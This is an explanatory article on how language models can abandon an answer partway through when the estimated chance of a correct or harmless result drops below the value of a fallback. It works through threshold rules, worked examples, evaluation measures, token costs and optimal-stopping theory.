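# Stopping partway: how a language model can abandon an answer when the risk rises

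## Declining before, during or after an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Such models sometimes give wrong answers in fluent prose, and sometimes write things that could do harm. One remedy is abstention, in which the system gives no answer and turns to a fallback, such as admitting ignorance or passing the question to a stronger model or a human. Most methods decide whether to abstain either before the model starts writing or after it finishes. A system can also decide while the model is writing, and stop the answer when the signs of error or harm become strong enough.

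*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory back to selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to label an input. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized it in 2010. Such a classifier decides once per input whether to decline, whereas a language model may take hundreds of steps to produce one answer and could stop at any of them.

### How an answer gets written

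A language model might be given this school question: "Pencils come in boxes of 24. A school orders 15 boxes and gives away 40 pencils. How many are left?" The model handles this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The prompt together with the part of the answer written so far is called the prefix. The model stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The full text it has written by then, including its reasoning, is called the trace. A good trace for this question might be "24 × 15 is 24 × 10 plus 24 × 5, so 240 + 120 = 360. Taking away 40 leaves 320."

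Most deployed systems choose each token by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. Suppose that after "240 +" the model gives "120" a probability of 95% and "100" a probability of 3%. It will occasionally draw "100", even though the prompt and the working up to that point are the same as when it draws "120". The wrong number is then part of the prefix, and the rest of the answer builds on it: "240 + 100 = 340. Taking away 40 leaves 300."

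In *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a test of code for cloud infrastructure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, and it was among the models whose results varied more between attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats each question as having its own success probability p for a given model and token budget. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.7, a single sample fails 30% of the time, and five samples all fail about 0.24% of the time.

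Harm also varies between samples of the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 samples of each prompt at each temperature. Most outputs were safe, but about 5.5% were unsafe even at temperature 0, where the model should in principle always take the most likely token. Failure rates estimated from only a few samples were near zero, so one safe answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

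The quantity that matters partway through an answer is the success probability given the prefix, V, which is the chance that the finished answer will be right, or harmless if harm is the concern. In the pencils example, using invented figures, V might be 0.9 on the prompt alone, still about 0.9 at "240 +", and 0.1 just after "100". V doesn't drop to zero because the model may still notice the mistake and correct it.

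Nobody can observe V directly, but a probe, a small classifier that outputs a probability, can estimate it from the model's hidden states. To compute the next token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) studied two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers each. Because a hidden state depends only on the prefix up to its own position, a probe can be used while the model is writing the answer, or even at the last token of the prompt, before the answer has begun.

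### Three moments of decision

An up-front refusal is based on the prompt alone. It takes the least compute, since the model writes no answer tokens, but it also uses the least information. The good pencil trace and the bad one start from the same prompt, so a rule that uses only the prompt has to refuse both or allow both. The prompt can still help predict whether an answer will succeed. Afzal and colleagues used a probe on the hidden state before the first answer token to predict success on mathematics problems with 60% to 76% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. They ran the models at temperature 0, which removes the sampling randomness that separates the two pencil traces.

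A system that decides after the answer is complete can check the whole trace. It can redo the sum, run the code or read the full text for harmful passages. By then it has generated every token, and the user has waited for all of them. Davidov and colleagues point to earlier findings that wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so the answers that a system discards at this point are often the ones that took the most compute. If the system is checking for harm, it must also withhold the text until the check is over, or the user will already have seen it.

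Abstaining mid-answer falls between abstaining before and after an answer, both in the computation used and in the information available. The simplest method is a fixed-position check, in which the system decides once, after a set number of tokens, whether to stop or finish the answer. That number is hard to choose. In the bad pencil trace, the slip comes at about the sixteenth token, so a check after ten tokens is too early to catch it, and a check after thirty comes when the answer is already complete. In their comparisons, Davidov and colleagues put the check at token 20 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and at token 100 on the competition problems of OlympiadBench. They call both choices arbitrary, because the best position depends on the dataset, the model and how often the system should abstain.

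Checking later in the answer doesn't always help either. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Afzal and colleagues' probe for Llama was right 60% of the time from the prompt alone, 51.5% a tenth of the way through the answer and 69.4% at the end. On olympiad problems, its accuracy stayed around 75% throughout. They placed their checks at tenths of the finished answer's length, which a running system can't know in advance. Their results therefore show how much information a partial answer holds, but don't directly give a deployable rule.

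The alternative is to check at every token. *LEMON* (2026) describes a monitor that runs beside the model. Each time the model samples a token, the monitor examines the prefix and either delivers the token or withholds it and ends the answer, so the user sees only what came before the first flag. Davidov and colleagues also check at every position, and their rule stops as soon as V falls below r, the value of the fallback on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. On the bad pencil trace, such a rule could stop right after "100" and avoid generating the rest of the working. Checking more often also creates more chances for error, since one mistaken reading anywhere in a long trace is enough to stop a good answer.

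### Reasons for abstaining

When a model abstains is a separate question from why. The usual scheme for both comes from *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), which defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and examines it from three perspectives.

The query perspective covers questions that nobody could answer as asked. The pencil question would be one if it left out the number of boxes. Wen and colleagues give examples such as "What causes the symptoms?", which is incomplete, and a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050, which nobody can know. The model-knowledge perspective covers questions that have an answer but that this particular model is unlikely to answer correctly, because the fact is obscure or the calculation is too long for it. The human-values perspective covers questions that a model should not answer even if it can. The pencil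 question would be one if the boxes held doses of poison and the asker wanted to know how many people they would kill. This perspective also covers questions that treat the model as a person, such as a request that it promise to keep a secret.

The reason for declining can affect when a model declines. In Wen and colleagues' formal version, the score for answerability takes only the prompt as input, while the score for the model's confidence takes both the prompt and the response. The score for human values comes in both forms, since a harmless prompt can lead to a harmful reply. In principle, a system can therefore judge whether a question is answerable before it starts writing. In practice, a gap in the question may only become obvious partway through the reasoning, for example at a step that multiplies 24 by a number the question didn't give.

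The survey sorts methods that act while a model is in use into input-processing, in-processing and output-processing. Mid-answer abstention belongs to in-processing, but that class also includes methods that sample several complete responses and abstain when they disagree, even though these do not require stopping partway. Wen and colleagues use "input-processing" mostly to mean judging whether a question is answerable or safe, while Davidov and colleagues use it to mean predicting from the prompt whether this model will succeed. Both judgements lead to a refusal before the answer begins, but one can be good where the other is poor.

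Researchers also need to define abstention before they count it, because two studies with different definitions can report different abstention rates for identical text. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and instructs it to accept "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, stated assumptions and complaints about the question. Under those instructions, "assuming 15 boxes, 320" is an abstention if the question never gave the number of boxes. Wen and colleagues classify replies that decline and then guess anyway as partial abstentions.

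### Early exit still gives an answer

Mid-answer abstention is easy to confuse with early exit, which also cuts a trace short. The difference lies in what the user gets. Reasoning models write in two phases, first a stretch of reasoning and then the response. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes the basic operation: keep the first B tokens of the reasoning, close it artificially, and ask for the answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, define early exit in the same way and test ten methods for choosing the moment. The purpose is to save tokens on reasoning that the model no longer needs. (Some older work uses "early exit" for something else again, namely stopping the calculation at an intermediate layer of the network.)

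Early-exit methods use many of the same signals as abstention, including hidden states, token probabilities and the agreement between successive trial answers. But they stop when the prefix looks good enough to answer from, whereas abstention methods stop when it looks unlikely to end well. Suppose that both pencil traces would continue with a check of the result. Exiting early at "320" skips a needless check, but exiting at "300" gives the user a wrong number and skips the check that might have caught it. Abstaining at "300" would have given the user no number.

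A model that stops reasoning once its answer seems confident or settled often gives a wrong answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested two common triggers for stopping on five models and five benchmarks. The trial answer was wrong 44% of the time when the model's confidence first passed 0.95, and 64% of the time when three trial answers in a row first agreed. The models may well have got many of those questions wrong even if they had reasoned to the end, so the figures don't measure the harm done by stopping early.

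Nguyen and colleagues describe the reverse, "reasoning collapse", in which a trace passes through a right answer, goes wrong and never recovers. When one exit gave a right answer, they counted how often later exits in the same trace gave a wrong one. The rate ran from 0.83% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, to 20.59% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a test of made-up facts. Some of these reversals are due to chance in sampling. In a separate experiment that sampled eight answers at each of many random positions, reversals exceeded what chance would explain by only 1.2% on average. For abstention, V therefore has to refer to the finished answer, and a probe that learned whether the working is correct so far would be predicting the wrong thing.

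### Counting good and bad stops

Suppose a model is given 100 questions like the one about pencils, all answerable and harmless, and would get 60 right if allowed to finish every answer. A mid-answer rule stops 30 of the traces.

| | Would end right | Would end wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 (false stops) | 24 | 30 |
| Let through | 54 | 16 (missed stops) | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

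The abstention rate is the share of prompts on which the system abstains, here 30%. Selective accuracy is the share of given answers that are right, here 54 out of 70, or 77%, compared with 60% if the system never stopped. A false stop cuts off an answer that would have been right, and a missed stop lets a wrong answer through. The same table works for harm, with "harmless" and "harmful" in place of "right" and "wrong".

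Selective accuracy means little without the abstention rate, because a rule that answered one easy question correctly and stopped the other 99 would score 100%. In the table, selective accuracy rises from 60% to 77%, but users get six fewer right answers. Wen and colleagues list a measure called effective reliability, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the total number of questions. In the table, it rises from 0.20 to 0.38. It scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, which will suit some uses and not others.

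False stops are also a narrower category than over-abstention in the survey. One measure in the survey counts every abstention on a question that deserved an answer. That would include all 30 in the table, even though 24 of those traces were heading for a wrong result. This seems too harsh for a mid-answer rule, which is meant to stop such traces.

A stopped answer has no ending to grade, so to count false stops, researchers have to let the trace run on and note where the rule would have cut it. Some false stops are due to chance and would occur even if the rule used the exact value of V. If V really is 0.1 after the slip in the pencil sum, one continuation in ten will correct the error and arrive at 320, and stopping that trace counts as a false stop.

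## Stopping when the answer is worth less than the fallback

When V is 0.1, stopping gives up one right answer for every nine wrong ones it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the user gets instead. Passing the question to a reviewer who gets such sums right nine times in ten is much better than continuing the trace. Giving a blank reply may not be better if a wrong answer would have done no harm. Davidov and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule, stopping when V falls below r, and prove several results about when it helps.

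### A reward at the end and a way out

They treat writing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice leads to a new situation and may bring a reward. The situation is the prefix, and the choice is the next token. The reward is 0 for every token before the end token, even one that completes a correct intermediate step. When the model picks the end token, the reward is 1 if the finished answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

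They add a stop action to this model at every position. It ends the trace, triggers the fallback and earns a reward r, where 0 < r ≤ 1.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it ends right and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward from a prefix is the probability that the answer will end right, which is V. Davidov and colleagues give an example in their slides for the paper. The task is to find half of 24, and the model has written "To halve 24 : 24". It continues with "÷" with a probability of 82%, which raises V to 0.95, or with "×" with a probability of 18%, which lowers V to 0.27. Before the choice, V is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities: 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83. V is the same kind of average at every prefix of an unfinished answer, so it has no built-in tendency to rise or fall as the answer grows. It changes only because sampling determines how the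 answer continues.

The score for the whole system is J, the average reward over all prompts and all the traces that the model might write for them. If *a* is the abstention rate and S the selective accuracy, then

J = *a*·r + (1 − *a*)·S

In the earlier table of 100 pencil questions, the system stopped 30 traces and got 54 of the other 70 right, so *a* is 0.3 and S is 0.77. If the fallback is worth 0.5, J is 0.15 + 0.54 = 0.69, compared with 0.60 for a system that never stops. If the fallback is worth only 0.1, J is 0.57, and the system would have done better to finish every answer. The break-even fallback value is r = 0.2, because six of the 30 stopped traces, or 20%, would have ended in correct answers.

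J doesn't include a penalty for generating tokens. Stopping after ten tokens gives the same r as stopping after a thousand, so J can account for savings in time and computation only through the choice of r.

In its general form, J also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the language model saved before it was trained with rewards. Developers subtract this penalty from the reward, and it grows as the trained model makes its own text more probable than the copy would. Without it, the model can collapse into a narrow range of outputs that score well. The reference model has no stop action, so Davidov and colleagues compute the penalty over ordinary tokens only. For some results they set its weight to zero, reasoning that people who use a finished model care about right answers and not about its closeness to an earlier version. S is then exactly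 the selective accuracy, which makes the rest of the argument easier to follow.

### From the objective to a threshold

Suppose that at some prefix the system stops with probability p and otherwise writes another token. If stopping is worth r and carrying on is worth C, the prefix is worth p·r + (1 − p)·C. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and choosing at random never does better. The system should stop if C is less than r and continue if C is greater. A trade-off across all prompts therefore reduces to comparing C with r at a single prefix.

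C, the value of carrying on, is hard to compute because it depends on whether the system will stop later, which depends on the stopping rule that C is supposed to determine. Changing the rule at one prefix changes C at every earlier prefix that can lead to it. In a small problem, one could settle the rule at the last position first and work backwards. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each of several hundred positions, so there are far too many prefixes to visit.

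Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity by replacing C with V, the value of the original model, which never stops. V doesn't depend on the stopping rule, so they can define it and try to estimate it before choosing a rule. At each position, the system stops if V is below r and otherwise samples the next token. In the example from the slides, with r at 0.5, it would continue at 0.83 and after "÷", then stop after "×".

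This shortcut can understate the value of carrying on, because V leaves out the option of writing a little more and then stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* argues in its appendix that the rule satisfies the condition on C anyway, but the calculation there sets the value of the next prefix to zero. The argument fails because, by a lemma in the same paper, an unfinished prefix is worth at least r under this rule. For a model that makes mistakes, the rule need not be the best one possible, since waiting for a few more tokens can give a better result.

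This circularity does not arise when there is only one decision per input, as in selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off between coverage, which is 1 − *a* here, and risk, which is 1 − S if every error has a loss of 1. The optimal rule for a fixed rejection penalty goes back to Chow in 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it as rejecting an input when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the penalty for rejecting. With a loss of 1 for an error and a rejection penalty of 1 − r, that means rejecting when V is below r. They also prove that a target error rate or a target coverage leads to the same kind of threshold rule. Such a target is harder to meet directly in a language model, because stops at all positions count towards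 one total while each decision uses a single prefix. J avoids this difficulty by assigning the same value to every stop.

### Why the rule does not hurt on average

Proposition 4.2 in the paper compares the rule with never abstaining. For any underlying model, J with the rule is at least r and at least as high as J without it. The rule strictly raises J exactly when the model has some chance of reaching a prefix where V is below r. The result holds with or without the drift penalty.

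The proof works backwards from the longest answer that the length limit allows. At the last position, the model can only end the answer. If V is below r there, stopping under the rule raises the prefix's value from V to r. Otherwise, the rule changes nothing. Either way, the prefix is worth no less than it would be without the rule. One token earlier, stopping again replaces V with the larger r. If the model continues instead, the prefix is worth the average of the prefixes one token later. None of those has lost value, so the average can't have fallen either. Repeating this step back to the prompt gives the result.

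In the example from the slides, with r at 0.5, the rule raises the value of the prefix ending in "×" from 0.27 to 0.5. If no other stops are possible, the value of the prefix before it rises from 0.83 to 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The idea is established in control theory, where a method called rollout picks each action by assuming that a fixed base policy will take over afterwards. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the corresponding guarantee that the new policy never has a higher expected cost than the base policy. Rollout also improves on its starting point without necessarily reaching the best result.

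Because the proposition guarantees that J is at least r, the system does at least as well as one that sends every prompt straight to the fallback. If *a*·r + (1 − *a*)·S is at least r, then S must also be at least r whenever the system answers anything. With exact values of V, a threshold of 0.9 would ensure that at least 90% of the given answers are right. Raising r therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for selective accuracy, but makes the system stop more often. Davidov and colleagues write at one point that a lower r yields higher selective accuracy, but this seems to be a slip, since accuracy rises with the abstention rate in their experiments.

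"Never worse" refers to average reward, with the fallback counted at r. Users can still get fewer right answers from the model, as in the table of pencil questions, where they got six fewer. If an operator sets r at 0.5 for a fallback that is worth only 0.1, the system can earn a high average reward while serving its users badly.

The proposition also assumes that V is known exactly at every prefix, which is not true of any deployed system. Each stop changes the expected reward by r − V, where V is the true value. If the estimate of V is never off by more than 0.1, the system stops only where the true V is below r + 0.1, so each stop lowers the expected reward by at most 0.1. With an abstention rate of 30%, J can then be at most 0.03 below that of a system that never stops. This bound holds only if the error is limited at every prefix, and an estimate that is accurate on average can still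 be far off at some of them.

### How much a stop can gain

The same formula for the effect of a stop gives the total gain from the rule:

gain in J = *a* × (r − average V at the moment of stopping)

In the table, the stopped traces would have reached the right answer 20% of the time. With r = 0.5, the gain is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09, which is the difference between 0.69 and 0.60.

Proposition 4.9 sets a limit on this gain. The rule stops at the first prefix where V is below r, so one token earlier V was still at least r. The gap between r and V at the stop therefore can't be larger than the amount by which V fell in that one token. Let L be the most that V can ever change from one token to the next. Then a stop partway through an answer gains at most L. A stop before the first token has no earlier prefix to compare with and gains at most r. If *a*₁ is the share of prompts on which the system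 stops before the first token, the limit is

gain in J ≤ *a*₁·r + (*a* − *a*₁)·L

Suppose r is 0.5 and L is 0.1, and the system stops immediately on 10% of prompts and partway through its answer on another 20%. The gain is then at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

Like Proposition 4.7 below, this result assumes that the drift penalty is zero, and it is more informative when L is smaller. For right-or-wrong rewards, L can always be set to 1, but the result is then almost useless to an operator. Davidov and colleagues argue that smaller values are plausible for step-by-step reasoning, because models sometimes catch their own mistakes with a phrase such as "wait", so one token doesn't settle the outcome. But L must be at least as large as the largest jump in V at any token, and some jumps are large. In their own example, V falls by 0.56 at "×", from 0.83 to 0.27, and in the pencil sum the invented fall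 at "100" was 0.8.

Stopping improves J substantially when one bad token drops V far below r, or when the prompt was unlikely to lead to a good answer from the start. If V sinks gradually, the rule stops the trace just below r, where stopping and continuing are worth nearly the same. J then hardly changes, though the system may save hundreds of tokens.

### Optimality for a model that makes no mistakes

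Proposition 4.7 gives a stronger result: the model combined with the rule achieves the highest J of any system that can write and stop. Davidov and colleagues assume here that V is known exactly and that the underlying model is already optimal, meaning that no other way of choosing tokens would earn a higher average reward.

At any prefix, an optimal model follows only continuations that lead to the best reward still reachable, because otherwise redirecting it there would improve it. V therefore equals the best reachable reward. Any other system with a stop action earns r when it stops and the text's reward when it finishes. Its average reward on a prompt can't exceed the largest of these rewards, so it is at most the greater of r and the best reachable reward, which is what the optimal model with the rule earns.

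The assumption that the model is optimal is very strong. With right-or-wrong rewards, an optimal model gives a right answer to every question for which some text would count as right. On the pencil question, its V is 1 at the prompt and stays at 1 until the answer is complete, because it never writes "240 + 100". If no text would count as right, V is 0 from the beginning. So the rule can stop an optimal model only before the first token, not partway through an answer.

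So the proposition doesn't show that the rule is the best way to stop a fallible model mid-answer, which is the case that matters in practice. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments meet neither condition, because they estimate V from data and use ordinary models. They also point out a more basic limit, which is that abstention can avoid bad outcomes but can't improve the answers the model finishes.

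### Putting a number on the fallback

To set r, an operator has to compare the fallback with a right answer and a wrong one. If the operator can value all three in money or some other unit, the conversion is

r = (fallback − wrong answer) / (right answer − wrong answer)

He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change the threshold, so only the rewards' relative sizes matter.

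Suppose first that the fallback is a cheap, reliable human reviewer who is right 95% of the time and charges $1 per review, and that a right answer is worth $20 more than a wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fee is 1/20 = 0.05, so r is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) likewise defines the loss from handing over a decision as the expert's errors plus a possible charge for asking. Under the test in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a system should consult an expert if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. At V = 0.6, a review would cut the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.05, a saving of 0.35 for a fee of 0.05, so the system should stop.

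With r at 0.90, the system stops many answers that would have been right. This is sensible because the reviewer would usually get those questions right too, for a small fee. If a review cost $10, r would be 0.45, and the system should stop only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. The 95% should be the reviewer's accuracy on the questions the system sends them. Those questions may be harder for people too, so using the reviewer's accuracy on all questions could make r too high.

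A bare "I don't know" is worth much less. It takes almost no computation to produce, but the user leaves without an answer. If a wrong answer is no worse than that, r is 0 and the system should never stop, because V can't fall below 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this point about exams and benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes giving "I don't know" 0 points and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Deducting 1 point sets the threshold at 0.5, and deducting 9 sets it at 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so t is the same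 quantity as r.

The value of r for a bare "I don't know" therefore depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer does. It may be close to 0 in a practice quiz and well above 0.9 for the dose of a medicine, even though the reply is worded the same in both cases.

An unnecessary refusal can have a negative value, for instance when the user then turns to customer support. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer −L and a refusal of an answerable question −C. (This L is unrelated to the L in Proposition 4.9.) They derive that the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L), which is the conversion formula above with their values. In their main setting, C is 2, so the threshold is 0.7 when L is 9 and 0.9 when L is 29. If L is less than 2, the threshold is negative and the model should always answer.

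Stating the threshold in the prompt does not ensure that a model will follow it. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, with prompts that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the average abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Davidov and colleagues' rule compares with r outside the language model, so it doesn't depend on the model following a stated number.

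### Patience with a nearly finished answer

Davidov and colleagues use one value of r for every prompt and every position, and they name this as a limitation. Lei and colleagues assign a separate error cost to each question, which suggests why r should vary between prompts. Davidov and colleagues are concerned with position within an answer, and argue that when the model has nearly solved a question, the answer is worth continuing even at moderate confidence.

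The value of stopping, r, falls as the answer proceeds, partly because a later stop saves less computation. Suppose that "I don't know" is worth 0.4 and that avoiding a whole long answer is worth another 0.1. Then r is 0.5 at the first token and about 0.4 ten tokens before the end, when there is little computation left to save. A trace with V at 0.45 should therefore stop if it has just begun but continue if it is almost done. The tokens already written are not themselves a reason to continue, because the system has used that computation either way.

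Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r depend on the prefix in future work. The guarantee of doing no worse than never abstaining would still hold, because each step of the proof compares V only with the value of stopping at the same prefix. An operator would still have to set r at each prefix, and accounting for the saved computation would require estimating how much of the answer remains.

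## What it costs to stop too early or too late

The threshold rule is guaranteed to do no worse on average than finishing every answer, but stopping at some other moment might have done better. Stopping too early loses answers that the model would have corrected. In the bad pencil trace, a stop after the slip gives up the one continuation in ten that corrects it. Stopping too late wastes the tokens written after the answer is lost, and a user who is reading along may already have seen false or harmful text.

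In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and asked the same model at each turn whether it could still finish within its budget. Ending a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This policy also missed many failures, stopping 124 of GPT-5.2 Instant's 215 failed runs and 62 of Claude Opus 4.7's 169. The warnings also came late. On runs that failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

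A better signal would reduce both errors. But even with the exact value of V, a system needs a rule for when to stop, and the threshold rule doesn't always work well.

### What a later check can recover

Suppose r is 0.4 and V starts at 0.5. The answer has two steps of working, then a final token that determines whether it is right. After the first step, V is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. If it is 0.7, it stays there through the second step. If it is 0.3, the second step repairs the mistake a quarter of the time, raising V to 0.9. Otherwise, V falls to 0.1.

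A system that never stops averages 0.5. A system that decides from the prompt alone gets the same average, because 0.5 is above r and so it never stops either. The threshold rule stops at 0.3 and averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. A system that waits until just before the final token does better, because it finishes the traces at 0.7 and 0.9 and stops only those at 0.1. It averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.6125.

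The difference of 0.0625 is what Davidov and colleagues call the recovery surplus. It comes from traces that dip below r, so that the threshold rule stops them, but would be above r again by the time of the later check. Here that happens to one trace in eight, and V then exceeds r by 0.5:

recovery surplus = 0.125 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.0625

Their Proposition 4.4 compares the threshold rule with any system that checks V once, at a fixed position k, and stops there if V is below r. The threshold rule's average reward is at least the single-check system's minus the recovery surplus at k. The proof compares the two systems on the same trace at position k. If the threshold rule has already stopped, it has received r, and the single-check system can do better only if V is now above r. If the threshold rule hasn't stopped, V is at least r, so both systems continue. After k, only the threshold rule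 can still stop a trace that goes wrong. It therefore loses at most the surplus relative to the single check, and its later stops may more than make up for that loss. In the example, there is no later position at which to stop, so the loss is the full 0.0625.

The surplus is zero if the threshold rule never stops before position k (Corollary 4.5). This is always true of a check on the prompt alone, since nothing comes before it. With exact values of V, the threshold rule therefore never earns less than an up-front refusal that uses the same r. The surplus is also zero if a trace that has fallen below r can't be back above it at position k (Corollary 4.6).

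The second condition is doubtful for models that check their own work. Self-correction can soften the falls in V, but it also helps a trace recover, so stopping after a fall is more likely to discard an answer that would have recovered.

### Waiting is free when tokens are

V has no built-in tendency to rise or fall, so it is what mathematicians call a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Waiting can still be useful, because the system can finish the answer if V rises or take the fallback if V falls.

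Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, compares this to a stock option. Even if the share price has no tendency to rise, the right to buy later at a fixed price is worth something, because the holder can use it if the price rises and ignore it if the price falls. At the prefix where V is 0.3, stopping earns 0.4. Waiting for the second step earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525 on average, although the average of V after that step is still 0.3.

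The same reasoning applies at every prefix. At the last moment, the system can choose the larger of r and V. On average, that choice is worth at least r and at least today's V, because today's V is the average of the final V. So waiting until the end to decide is never worse on average than deciding earlier, provided that tokens cost nothing, nobody sees the text before the end, and the fallback keeps its value. A system that would have stopped sooner can instead let the trace run and take the fallback at the end if V is still low.

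J doesn't penalize extra tokens, so waiting until the last moment to decide whether to stop scores at least as high on J as Davidov and colleagues' rule. Their experiments on mathematics don't include this comparison, because the competing methods decide from the prompt or at one fixed token. The argument for stopping partway therefore depends on something J doesn't measure, such as the price of computation, the user's time or the harm done by text the user has already read.

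### A price on each token

Let c be the cost of one more token, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1. Let m be the number of tokens that the model would still write, on average, if it finished the answer. Finishing regardless is then worth V − c·m. The best plan for carrying on may be worth more, because the system can still stop later. If *w* is that extra worth, the system should stop when

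V + *w* − c·m < r

Because *w* is never negative, stopping can be best only where V − c·m is at or below r. If tokens are free, the best threshold on V is therefore never higher than the fallback value r. If tokens have a price, the best threshold is r + c·m − *w*. The cost of the remaining tokens, c·m, raises the threshold and the value of waiting, *w*, lowers it, so it can be above or below r.

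The example shows both effects. At V = 0.3, waiting for the second step gains 0.525 − 0.4 = 0.125 before costs, so stopping is right only if the remaining tokens cost more than 0.125. At V = 0.7, stopping is right once the remaining tokens cost more than 0.3, even though V is far above r.

How many tokens that is depends on the penalty per token. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) trained rules for cutting reasoning short at a range of penalties. For one model, the positive penalties ran from 0.000001 to 0.0001 per token. At 0.0001, a total penalty of 0.125 equals 1,250 tokens. At 0.00001, it equals 12,500, which is longer than that model's average trace on competition problems. When the penalty per token is small, a system should therefore often keep going even if V is well below r, as long as there is a real chance of recovery.

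The following table uses a price of 0.0001 per token and assumes that the first step takes 500 tokens and the second 1,500. It leaves out the cost of the final token.

| Plan | Average reward, free tokens | Average tokens | Average reward after token costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback at once | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Finish every answer | 0.500 | 2,000 | 0.300 |
| Stop when V first falls below r | 0.550 | 1,250 | 0.425 |
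| Decide just before the final token | 0.6125 | 2,000 | 0.4125 |

The threshold rule now comes out slightly ahead because the first step is short and the second is long. If both steps carried the same penalty, stopping at 0.3 would never be the best plan in this example. Deciding at the last moment would be better up to a penalty of about 0.106 per step, and refusing at the start would be better above that. Stopping partway is worthwhile when a short beginning gives a good indication of how a long answer will end.

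Davidov and colleagues' results suggest that in mathematics, a stop often comes early enough to save most of the tokens. When the threshold was set to stop 10% of answers, the average stop came before the halfway point of the full trace, and when it was set to stop 90%, the average stop came within the first 15%. These timings don't show how many of the stopped traces would have recovered.

### The theory of optimal stopping

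Deciding when more information is no longer worth gathering is an old problem in statistics. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald studied tests that, after each observation, either reach a conclusion or take another observation. In 1952, J. Laurie Snell extended the theory to stopping problems in general. The standard solution works backwards from the last position, where the value of a prefix is the larger of the values of stopping and finishing. At each earlier position, it is the larger of the value of stopping now and the average value one step later minus a penalty for that step. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the resulting sequence of values, called the Snell envelope, to decide how many layers of a network to run.

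In the example with priced tokens, the calculation starts just before the final token, where the prefixes at V = 0.9 and V = 0.1 are worth 0.9 and 0.4. At V = 0.3, continuing is worth 0.525 − 0.15 = 0.375, so the system should stop and take 0.4. At V = 0.7, continuing is worth 0.55, so it should continue. The start is worth the average of 0.55 and 0.4, minus 0.05 for the first step, which gives the 0.425 in the table.

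This is infeasible for a language model, so researchers make simplifying assumptions. Shaikh assumes that every token provides a signal about the outcome, such as the model's uncertainty, and that these signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. The best decision then depends only on the current V and the position, and Shaikh proves that the best rule under this assumption is a threshold on V that may vary with position.

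Shaikh simulated a small model that had 40 tokens per answer and a 60% chance of being right. It could hand the question to a stronger model that was right 90% of the time. The penalties were 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each token, which makes r equal to 0.75. The best threshold for handing over started at 0.02 and rose to 0.08, then jumped to 0.75 at the last token. Waiting one more token added so small a penalty, and the signals were so informative, that handing over early made sense only for answers that were almost certain to be wrong.

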